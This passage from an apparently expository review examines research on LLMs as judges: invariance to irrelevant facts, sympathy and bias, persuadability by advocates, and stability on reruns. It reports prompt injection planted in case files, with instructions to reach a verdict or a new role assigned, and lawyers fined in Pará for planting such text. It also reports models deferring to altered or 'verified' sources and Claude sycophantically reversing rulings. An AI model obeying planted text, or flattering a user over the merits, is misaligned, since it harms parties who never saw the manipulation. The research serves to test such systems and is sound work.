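Correct(*f*) = E[ 1{ *f*(*τ*(*x*)) = *y*_τ } ]

The third system scores 0.55 on this measure. Invariance has a similar gap, because a system that wrongly convicts in both versions of a case still counts as invariant, so an examiner also needs to check whether the original decisions were correct.

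The flaw probably does not affect Chen and colleagues' results. Their appendix defines change alignment differently, as an average score on the relevant changes, and they scored the systems' answers against the statutes that apply after the change. They separately report how often the new answer was exactly right.

### GPT-5.2 with and without a solver

Chen and colleagues mainly compare GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, with LexGuard, a system they built around the same model. Both had to list the articles of the criminal code that apply to a case. When the case changed in a legally relevant way, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 on change alignment and gave exactly the right new list 69 per cent of the time. LexGuard scored 0.84 and was exactly right 77 per cent of the time.

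In LexGuard, one copy of the model reads the file as a prosecutor and another as defence counsel, and each extracts facts and proposes statutory articles. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, then tests the facts against statutes that Chen and colleagues have translated into formal conditions. In a drug case, the solver starts with the rule for large quantities and moves to less serious ones until the facts satisfy a rule's conditions. The formal conditions do not mention the defendant's sex or wealth, so neither can affect this step.

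However, the solver cannot check whether the facts it receives are true, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors in extracting them can carry through to the result. Their worked example seems to contain such errors. The file says that police arrested a man for selling two grams of methamphetamine, and that he had earlier spent time in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. It does not mention any earlier conviction. But the two copies of the model recorded that he had turned himself in and that he had previous convictions. The solver's logic was sound, but it used these facts to classify him as a repeat offender who should receive a heavier punishment.

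Both systems did much worse at ignoring irrelevant material. Chen and colleagues tested this only by adding misleading text to the file. Some of the text cited invented legal authority, and some contained instructions to reach a particular verdict, assigned the model a new role or imitated the format of an answer. With this text added, GPT-5.2 returned the same list of articles only about 6 per cent of the time, and LexGuard did so 26 per cent of the time.

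These figures make the systems look less stable than they would be on a simple verdict, because the real cases in the test involve four or five articles on average and replacing one counts as a change. GPT-5.2 scored 0.40 under attack and LexGuard 0.56 on a measure that gives partial credit for getting some of the articles right. The task was also very hard, and even without the misleading text, LexGuard's list was exactly right in only about 5 to 11 per cent of these cases. Some lists might also have changed if the researchers had run the same file twice.

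Even so, the result matters for a court, because the parties write much of the file and each has a motive to add such text. Chen and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5.2 to separate the facts from any instructions in the file, and giving it examples of how to do so. Neither improved invariance much, and it stayed between 4 and 7 per cent. A tribunal could remove obvious commands before the model reads a submission, but an invented precedent would be harder to filter out.

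### A war-crimes appeal

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested human judges in a similar way in 2016. They gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted him of aiding war crimes, then acquitted him on appeal. The legal question was whether someone who supports an army must have "specifically directed" that support towards its crimes to be guilty of aiding them.

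Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the others received one that did not, which favoured upholding it. They also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat was a Croat who regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither description bears on where the military support went.

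When the precedent favoured conviction, every judge who had Vuković's case upheld the conviction, but only about 40 per cent of those who had Horvat's case did. Judges were more likely to uphold a conviction when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured conviction, which neither formalism nor realism would predict. This may be due to chance, because there were about eight judges for each version of the case.

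In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, running each of the four versions 25 times. When the precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction in all 25 runs and Vuković's in 24 of 25. Across all the runs, the defendant's character made no statistically significant difference. In this respect, GPT-4o resembled the 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested in a follow-up.

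Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, which seems generous. Their figures imply that it still upheld the conviction about 76 per cent of the time when the precedent favoured reversal. The rate was 98 per cent when the precedent favoured conviction, so the model did respond to precedent, but usually not enough to change the outcome. Posner and Saran suggest that it may be biased towards upholding decisions because most real appeals fail. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so upholding the conviction was not clearly an error, and the experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a system changes its decision when it should.

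All 100 runs came from GPT-4o, so they show how stable its decisions are on this one case. They are not equivalent to a sample of 100 judges, and they provide little evidence about other cases.

### What the judges left out of their reasons

Spamann and Klöhn asked the judges for a short explanation, and Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o for the same. None of the judges mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced them. They wrote about precedent, the statute and the meaning of aiding a crime. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite ruling, perhaps because they had only an hour to decide.

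The experiment cannot show whether the judges failed to notice that Horvat's remorse affected them, or noticed and left it out of their opinions because it was not a proper legal ground. Either way, someone who read only the opinions would have thought the judges were following the law. The influence appeared only when researchers compared rulings on different versions of the case, so reading an AI system's reasons would not be enough to rule out a similar influence.

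Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. The model then mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work in its reasons but dismissed it, and the defendant's character still had no significant effect on its rulings. When they asked it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and gave policy arguments for doing so. Its answers varied with the defendant's character only when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. The instructions thus affect how the model decides, so a test result for one set of instructions may not hold for another.

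### The same appeal on newer models

The file was too long for GPT-4o to process in full. The trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, so Posner and Saran first had the model summarise it and the precedent. They later repeated the experiment on newer models, some of which could process the whole file, and ran each at two temperature settings.

None of the models that worked from summaries showed a sympathy effect. Among those that read the full file, the effect appeared in four of the eight combinations of model and temperature. Meta's Llama 4 Scout showed it at both temperatures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed it in reverse at one temperature, upholding the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often. Gemini 3 Pro, also from Google, showed no effect at either.

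Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed the details that made a defendant sympathetic. But by their own account, those details were in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. A longer file may make a model more sensitive to such details, or the models themselves may differ.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved differently at different temperatures, which is a reason to test a model at more than one setting. At a temperature of 1, it followed the precedent and showed a sympathy effect. At 0.7, the sympathy effect disappeared, but a precedent for upholding the conviction made the model more likely to reverse it.

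### A car accident in two states

Because a war-crimes appeal is unusual, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) turned to an ordinary case, a car accident dispute that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. Beatrice Parker was badly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving, and her losses for pain, disfigurement and similar harms came to $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law capped it at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

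A court in Wyoming had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, and one in South Dakota the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states while the friends lived in the other, so moving the court from Wyoming to South Dakota reversed the correct answer. Klerman and Spamann also varied which of the friends was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

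By this standard, the judges followed the law 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions of the case. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but GPT-4.1 scored only 50. It was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, because it always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, regardless of the governing rule. Testing it only on South Dakota cases would have revealed no errors.

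The 52 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. Each of the eight versions went to only 2 to 13 of the 61 judges. Wyoming's rule was clear, and 10 of the 13 judges who had a Wyoming case followed it. Of the 29 rulings that Klerman and Spamann counted as errors, 26 came from South Dakota cases.

Posner and Saran doubt that all of these were errors. Under the South Dakota standard, judges must also consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, and they may decide that these places matter more than where the parties lived. One judge reasoned that Kansas law should apply because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. If the standard permits that conclusion, GPT-5's perfect score shows that its answers matched the researchers' reading of the law, and the judges who disagreed with that reading may have been using their discretion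 properly.

Discretion does not explain everything, though. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings, the judges missed a legally relevant fact. They wrote that the friends lived in different states, but Rodgers had moved after the accident, and the legal test depends on where the parties lived when it happened.

Another possible explanation is that the judges thought the cap was unjust. They applied Kansas law in 31 per cent of cases, although by the researchers' standard it was the correct law in 46 per cent. Two Wyoming judges avoided the cap by using a public policy exception. The sample is too small to confirm a tendency to avoid the cap, but some of the weaker models also avoided it.

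### Is ignoring sympathy a virtue?

Given these results, a formalist would prefer GPT-5 to the judges. Posner and Saran resist this conclusion in both papers. Their main argument in *Judge AI* is that GPT-4o decided like the students. If it was a better judge than the professionals, then so were the students, and Posner and Saran think nobody would accept that.

This argument proves less than suggested. The experiment tested only how well people ignored a defendant's remorse in a written file. Law students might do that better than judges and still be worse at running a trial, questioning a witness or seeing the consequences of an order. Similarly, a system may be better than judges at one part of the job without being a better judge overall.

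Posner and Saran's stronger argument is that legislators cannot foresee every case, and that judges who bend a rule when it would produce an absurd or cruel result may keep the law acceptable to the public. Posner and Saran also doubt that one model could reproduce the variety of views among judges. A system that always applied the rule as written would lose these benefits in the cases that legislators had failed to foresee.

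Formalists can reply that judges also bend rules in ways that do harm. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant might fail to return to court, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following an algorithm's predictions instead could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9 per cent without any increase in crime.

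A realist does not have to defend everything that influences judges. A judge who spares an injured woman an arbitrary cap is recognisably trying to do justice, and could argue for it openly. It is much harder to argue that a man's later work for reconciliation affects whether he aided a massacre. Legislators who want adjudicators to show mercy can make hardship or remorse legally relevant, and an examiner can then test whether a system responds to it. Where competent lawyers disagree about whether a fact should matter, as with the tenant who missed her deadline because she was in hospital, the examiner should accept either answer.

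Posner and Saran point out that an AI judge that faithfully imitated human judges would sometimes decide a case on sympathy and then write an opinion about precedent. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

### Wealth, prestige and bad smells

Sympathy is one of many irrelevant influences. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 factors on 16 models. The researchers built JudiFair, a set of 177,100 case descriptions, from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or the level of the court, and asked the models to sentence the defendant. They removed cases in which the detail could be legally relevant. For example, a defendant's occupation usually should not matter, but it may in a bribery case.

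With the temperature at zero, changing an irrelevant detail changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases on average. Some of these changes were random, so Hu and colleagues also looked for changes in a consistent direction. Testing 96 details at the usual significance thresholds would produce several false positives by chance, so they checked whether each model had more significant results than chance would explain. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at this temperature did. When the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences. When household registration did, people registered in rural areas received longer ones. Other researchers have found both patterns in human courts.

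The models whose sentencing came closest to that of real judges tended to be the most biased, perhaps because a model that learns to match past sentences also learns what improperly influenced them. Models that sentenced more randomly showed less bias, but Hu and colleagues think the randomness may only have hidden it. A tribunal should therefore not assume that an erratic system is fair because it shows no visible bias.

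JudiFair shows that these failures were common, but it is a poor guide to today's best systems. Most of the 16 models were small or medium-sized and did not produce extended reasoning before answering. The one reasoning model that Hu and colleagues discuss, a DeepSeek model, was not significantly fairer. On average, the sentences the models gave differed from the real ones by more than five years, so no court could have used them.

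*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested newer models, including versions of GPT-5, on short stories adapted from psychology experiments. In one, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and in some versions the classmate breaks it. All five models rated the student's moral character higher when she was the victim, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people. Models also awarded employees about 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation for discrimination when the employer was a prestigious company, compared with 3 times as much in research on human decisions. An expert witness's university affected the models less than it affected people.

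These results are only suggestive, because Liu used one story for most comparisons and ran each version about ten times per model. The details may also have been relevant. A model might assume that a famous company pays higher salaries, and therefore that its employees lost more. In another story, either a doctor or a receptionist steals from patients, and a court might properly treat the doctor's theft as a worse breach of trust. Changing one detail may lead a model to fill in others differently, a general problem that Gui and Toubia raised in 2025 and that Posner and Saran discuss. An examiner could avoid this by stating the salaries in both versions of the case.

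Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used material unrelated to the question. They took the idea from experiments suggesting that pleasant smells make people more helpful and that lawnmower noise makes them less helpful. Before asking a model about a moral choice, they showed it either a short story about something such as a picnic or a foul smell, or a picture of scenery or garbage. They tested GPT-4.1 and small models from three other families.

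The effects were sometimes large even when the right choice was obvious, as in deciding whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made a small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action. But neutral stories, such as one about getting ready for work, had much of the same effect. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model, so most of the drop in the Llama model came from adding unrelated text of any kind.

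In another test, Shaw and colleagues asked models to judge other people's everyday behaviour and found that the emotional content of stories shown to the models affected their answers. Unpleasant stories made one of Google's small Gemma models more likely to call the behaviour wrong, by 48 percentage points compared with no story and 53 compared with a neutral one. On longer accounts of real disputes, the stories still shifted the models' answers, but not in a consistent direction.

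None of these were legal cases, and three of the four model families were represented only by small models. But real case files often contain unpleasant and irrelevant material, such as photographs, angry letters and accounts of old quarrels. An examiner who adds such material to a test case should also prepare a version with dull material of the same length. Otherwise, the examiner could not tell whether a ruling changed because of the emotional content or the extra length. The two faults need different remedies, since a clerk can shorten a file but cannot remove a distressing photograph that is also evidence.

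## Can argument change its mind without the better advocate always winning?

Changing the facts of a case tests only part of reasons-responsiveness. Parties also argue about what agreed facts mean in law, and a good argument should be able to change a ruling even when the facts don't change.

### The right to be heard

Lawyers call the right to be heard *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, give two grounds for it. Modern lawyers usually see a hearing as something each party is owed as a matter of fairness, while the classical tradition also held that a judge who had heard both sides was more likely to be right. On either ground, as on Fuller's account, a hearing is pointless if no argument can move the judge, so the right requires a judge who can be persuaded as well as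 a procedure for hearing the parties.

In *Republican Party of Minn. v. White* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota rule that barred judicial candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal questions. The Court wrote that judges may hold opinions about the law, and that a judge with none at all would be unqualified. It described open-mindedness as a willingness to consider opposing views and remain open to persuasion, which gives each litigant "at least some chance" of winning a legal point, though not an equal one. By that standard, an LLM with a settled leaning on a point of law could still give a fair hearing, as long as a good enough argument would change its ruling.

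A hearing is also unfair if the judge is too easily persuaded. Suppose a landlord hires an excellent lawyer and the tenant argues her own case badly. If the ruling depends only on who argued better, the landlord wins by paying for a good lawyer, whatever the merits of the case. Suttle and Lillis say judges therefore need intellectual autonomy, the ability to form their own view of a case without undue influence from the lawyers. A judge who always agrees with the last or most convincing speaker lacks this autonomy.

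The demands that a judge be open to argument and not always side with the better advocate conflict mainly in hard cases. A competent judge should reach the right answer when the law is clear, however well the other side argues. But when competent lawyers disagree about the answer, argument may properly decide the case, and it is difficult to say how much influence is too much.

### An experiment with better and worse advocates

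Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability, which is how far a decision depends on the quality of the arguments. They used 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Since competent experts had reached different conclusions, neither outcome was plainly wrong.

Four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then gave a judge model the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from different advocates, and asked which party should win. They ran about 24,000 trials on 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning before it answered.

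Each advocate argued for either side at random, so over many trials none had the benefit of better cases. An advocate that won much more than half the time must have done so through its arguments. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, the judge's pairwise persuadability is

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins, so adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate. Population persuadability combines all six pairs of advocates:

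*p*_pop = Σ |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*N*

where *N* is the total number of trials. Because the formula ignores which advocate won more, luck alone pushes the score above zero. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments completely would still score about 0.04 on average.

All 20 set-ups scored higher than that. Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time on average. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 66 to 73 per cent of trials when GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, and over 90 per cent when one DeepSeek model was.

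### Independence or incomprehension?

A judge may score low because it decides independently, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, in which case both advocates win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis used two other tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, a model decided a case on the facts alone, then decided it again after reading an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, with no reply from the other side.

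| Judge model | Population persuadability | Rulings that changed with the order | Rulings that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns), more reasoning | 0.110 | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.185 | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.195 | 26% | 93% |
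| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 82% |

Mistral's Magistral Small was about as persuadable as GPT-5.1 when given arguments for both sides. But a one-sided argument changed 86 per cent of its rulings, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-5.1's. Almost any argument could change its ruling, so it had little basis for choosing between two opposing arguments.

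GPT-5-nano did worse still. Reversing the order changed its ruling 58 per cent of the time, more than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. It had a statistically significant preference for one party in only six to eight of the 15 cases, compared with 11 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano was also the least persuadable model, so a tribunal that chose on that measure alone would have picked it.

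Suttle and Lillis also ran the one-sided test as a conversation, in which the model could see its first ruling and the opposing argument arrived as the user's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling 55 per cent of the time, up from 11, while GPT-5.1 changed its ruling less often. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. They think hearing two advocates largely removes the problem because there is no single user to agree with. The problem might return if a tribunal sent the parties a draft ruling and let the loser respond, since the loser's objection would then be the latest message.

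### Who speaks first

The order of the arguments should not affect the result. By Suttle and Lillis's figures, five of the 20 set-ups significantly favoured the party read second and two favoured the party read first, although the paper's text gives the total number of biased set-ups as eight. Other models had no overall preference but changed many individual rulings when the order changed.

Some of these changes are random. Suttle and Lillis measured how consistently each model decided the cases without any arguments, but their conclusion that order made a substantial difference beyond this randomness is too strong for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time, so two runs could disagree by chance up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15 per cent, of the time. It changed only 11 per cent of its rulings when the order changed, which chance alone may explain. Claude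 Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so two runs would disagree by chance at most 6 per cent of the time. It changed 18 per cent of its rulings when the order changed, which does suggest an order effect, unless reading arguments made its answers less stable in general.

A tribunal could look for this fault in every case by running the file in both orders.

### Legal content or polish

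An advocate can win by raising a legal point that the judge would otherwise have missed, which should improve the decision, or by wording the same points more attractively, which should not affect it. To find out which persuaded the models, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If legal content was decisive, the summary should have made a large difference.

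GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued before four judge models against a copy of itself that had not seen the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but the difference was small. Its win rate ranged from 51 to 68 per cent, and only one result was statistically significant on its own. Content therefore had some effect, but the experiment does not show how much of the gap between good and bad advocates is due to content.

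Persuadability was also lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis assume that models have better knowledge of American law and suggest that this helps the models identify good legal arguments. There were only five cases from each country, however, so the difference may be due to the particular cases.

The number of arguments affected some models' decisions. In all four Qwen3 set-ups, the advocate who made more points won more often, up to 59 per cent of the time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model would decide a case could add or drop arguments to suit it.

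Suttle and Lillis also showed two law graduates pairs of arguments for the same side and asked which was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither put GPT-4o last, though the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive, so the judge models may respond to qualities that lawyers do not value. But the graduates are a weak standard, because they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, little more than chance would produce.

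### Deference to claimed authority

Advocates also try to persuade judges by citing authority, so a judge must be able to tell whether the authority is genuine and still in force. A later law may have repealed the cited regulation, for example. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about European Union law. Each question concerned two legal acts, one of which affected the other, such as by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity.

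The models answered from memory, with the genuine texts, and with misleading versions in which an AI model had changed details such as dates, the scope of a rule or its relation to other rules. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, answered 62.6 per cent of the questions correctly from memory and 92.5 per cent with the genuine texts, but only 13.4 per cent with the altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5, 97.5 and 14.0 per cent in the same conditions. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so the altered texts led the models to wrong answers. On at least 49 per cent of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B was right from memory and wrong after reading the altered text.

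The results suggest that a tribunal cannot rely on a model to detect false sources. The tribunal would need to supply the official texts itself instead of using the parties' copies. Still, it is often sensible for a model to follow a document over what it learned in training, because the law may have changed since then. A human judge who saw only a forged copy of a regulation might make the same mistake.

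Molfetta and colleagues also argue that models are especially deferential in law, but their figures give only limited support for this. Four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones, and only the two GPT-OSS models scored much higher. The paper's claim that larger models are more easily misled is also doubtful. A small Llama model did get the best score with altered legal texts, 31.8 per cent, but size made little difference within model families. GPT-OSS scored 13.7 per cent with 20 billion parameters and 13.4 with 120 billion, while Qwen3 improved from 17.7 per cent with 4 billion to 20.3 with 8 billion.

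The test also covered changes in legal standards, including cases where a later act implicitly repealed an earlier one. Given the genuine texts, the Llama model answered 62 per cent of these questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 99 per cent. Gemini's result suggests that a current model can work out whether a provision is still in force, though Molfetta and colleagues say current models lack the logic to do so. But Gemini followed false texts just as readily, and its score on the same kind of question fell to about 5 per cent when it was given altered versions.

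Some newer models also trust a claimed source too readily. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, the note reversed 45 to 88 per cent of the answers that had been correct without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. The note usually had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

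Kumar and Chopra then removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement from three models. The models followed wrong sources about 65 to 80 percentage points less often, but how often they followed users changed much less. Training a model not to flatter its user may therefore do little to stop it trusting a brief that merely calls its sources verified. Putting such a brief last may make this worse. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim to the end of the prompt made all five models more deferential, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

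A party can also steer a model by planting text in a filing. This matters more when the model is a judge than when it is an assistant, because a user can discard an assistant's bad answer, but a ruling binds an opponent who may never have seen the planted text. A labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará detected such an attempt and fined two lawyers, according to the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026).

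### How easily do advocates move human judges?

Human judges also change their minds after hearing argument, and many value argument for that reason. In 1982 and 1983, two judges on the same American appeal court, Myron Bright and Richard Arnold, recorded their views of cases before and after oral argument. Johnson, Spriggs and Wahlbeck (2007), in *Oral Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court*, report that Bright changed his view in 31 per cent of cases, but Arnold did so in only 17 per cent.

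These records don't show whether the judges responded to good points or skilful speaking. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) compared the justices' votes with the grades Justice Harry Blackmun gave the lawyers who appeared before him. A justice was much more likely to vote for the side whose lawyer had argued better, according to the abstract quoted by Washington Monthly. But a lawyer with a strong case will find it easier to argue well, so some of the effect may come from the merits. Suttle and Lillis avoided this problem by assigning advocates to sides at random. They say researchers still need to compare the models with senior lawyers and judges.

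Order can affect people too. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, asked 553 people in two experiments to decide whether an employee had stolen money from a company safe. The evidence participants saw last influenced them more. They were lay people who could not go back to earlier evidence, so the result may not hold for a judge with a written file. Earlier studies of legal decisions had mixed results, and some found an advantage for whoever spoke first.

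Legal systems don't agree on the best order of arguments either. In closing arguments, American federal procedure gives the prosecution the last word, while German law gives it to the defendant. Human judges can be swayed by the order of arguments too, but that doesn't excuse the same fault in an AI judge.

### What would count as passing?

Suttle and Lillis do not think there is a correct level of persuadability, and they say that deciding how much is too much is a political question. A tribunal can still set a useful test if it measures different kinds of influence separately.

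The easiest cases to start with are those with a settled answer. An examiner can pair a clumsy argument for the right side with an excellent one for the wrong side. The AI should still rule for the right side, and any ruling for the wrong side is an error, however persuadable one thinks a judge should be.

In hard cases, the examiner can keep the legal points the same and vary only how well an advocate expresses them. Suppose a tenant's plainly written submission wins 50 out of 100 trials against a fixed opposing argument. A lawyer's polished version of the same points should also win about 50. If the examiner then adds a relevant precedent missing from the first version, the tenant should win more often. A system that goes from 50 wins to 52 with better prose, and to 70 with the precedent, is responding mainly to law. If most of that increase came from the prose instead, the system would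 be responding mainly to style. Nobody can say exactly how many wins the precedent should add, but it should clearly matter more than the prose.

The examiner should also reverse the order of the arguments and check that rulings change no more often than they do when the system reads the same file twice. In some test cases, a party should cite an altered statute, with the official version available, to see whether the system checks the citation.

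A system could pass all of these tests and still favour parties with better lawyers, because good lawyers find points that others miss. The law tolerates some of this advantage with human judges. One reasonable limit would be that the gap in results between strong and weak advocates is no wider before the system than before experienced judges who read the same submissions. To set that limit, researchers would first have to run Suttle and Lillis's experiment on judges.

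## Does it decide like cases alike and keep to its commitments?

Two tenants with the same facts and the same arguments should get the same result, though a new argument may properly change a ruling. A decision-maker can be consistent by giving the same answer each time it reads the same file, or by applying the same norm to different files. A third kind of consistency, and the only one that amounts to commitment, is keeping to a norm it has declared when something pushes the other way, such as a sympathetic or powerful party.

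Suppose a model counts Saturdays as working days when a tenant misses a deadline, but not when a landlord does. It could give the same ruling every time it reviews the same file and still have no single norm about Saturdays. Another model might treat landlords and tenants alike until a case would cost the government millions, and then count the days in the government's favour. That model applies one norm across ordinary cases but isn't committed to it.

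### The same answer to the same case

If a model finds for the claimant in 14 of 20 runs on an identical file, its stability on that file is 70 per cent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured stability on 500 hard questions from US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder for other models to recognise. They asked each of three models every question 20 times, with the temperature at zero.

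Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any. In one dispute over commercial speech, the law allowed a restriction only if it was no more extensive than necessary. All three models wrote that the restriction met this test in some runs and failed it in others. A party who received one of these opinions could not have told that chance had affected the result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a judge in Virginia who lost his post after settling a custody question with a coin toss.

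They counted a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed, which makes the problem look larger than it would be for a single litigant. A model that gives its usual answer 98 per cent of the time would still give at least one different answer on about a third of questions, because 1 − 0.98²⁰ is about 0.33. On many of the questions counted as unstable for GPT-4o and Gemini, the model gave its usual answer just under 100 per cent of the time.

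All three models date from 2024. Later results are more encouraging, although they come from different tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom changed its answer when Suttle and Lillis gave it the same appeal again. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement, such as that one party may copy confidential information. They paired each of 30 contracts with one statement and asked about each pair 12 times, varying the format of the request. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all 12 times for 28 of the 30 contracts, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 25. In a follow-up with 12 identical requests, Sonnet 5 did so for 29. But reading a contract for one point is usually easier than deciding an appeal that divided three judges.

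Outside law, newer models can still vary a good deal when rerun. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, returned their most common verdict on security about 81 per cent of the time over ten runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an LLM judged which of two closely matched models had answered better, and 21.2 per cent of the outcomes on individual questions changed on an identical rerun. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. A tribunal that tracked only the share of claims it allowed each month could likewise miss inconsistency in individual cases.

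### Taking a majority vote

A tribunal could run the model several times and follow the majority. Suppose a case has two possible outcomes and the model gives its usual one with probability *s*, independently on each run. Two runs disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), and a majority of five returns the usual answer with probability

*s*⁵ + 5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + 10*s*³(1 − *s*)²

| Stability | Two single runs disagree | A majority of five gives the usual answer | Two majorities of five disagree |
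|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 32% | 94% | 11% |
| 65% | 45.5% | 76% | 36% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 59% | 48% |

Voting across five runs removes most of the variation when stability is 80 per cent, but it barely helps at 55 per cent, where two parties with identical cases would still get opposite results almost half the time. The tribunal would need about 245 runs at 55 per cent to match the reliability of five runs at 80 per cent, and even then it would learn only that the model leans slightly one way.

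The cases that voting fails to settle are mostly close ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. Over five passes, Jev changed its verdict on about 3 per cent of the chemistry items it graded, and its average probability for each of those items was between 0.4 and 0.6.

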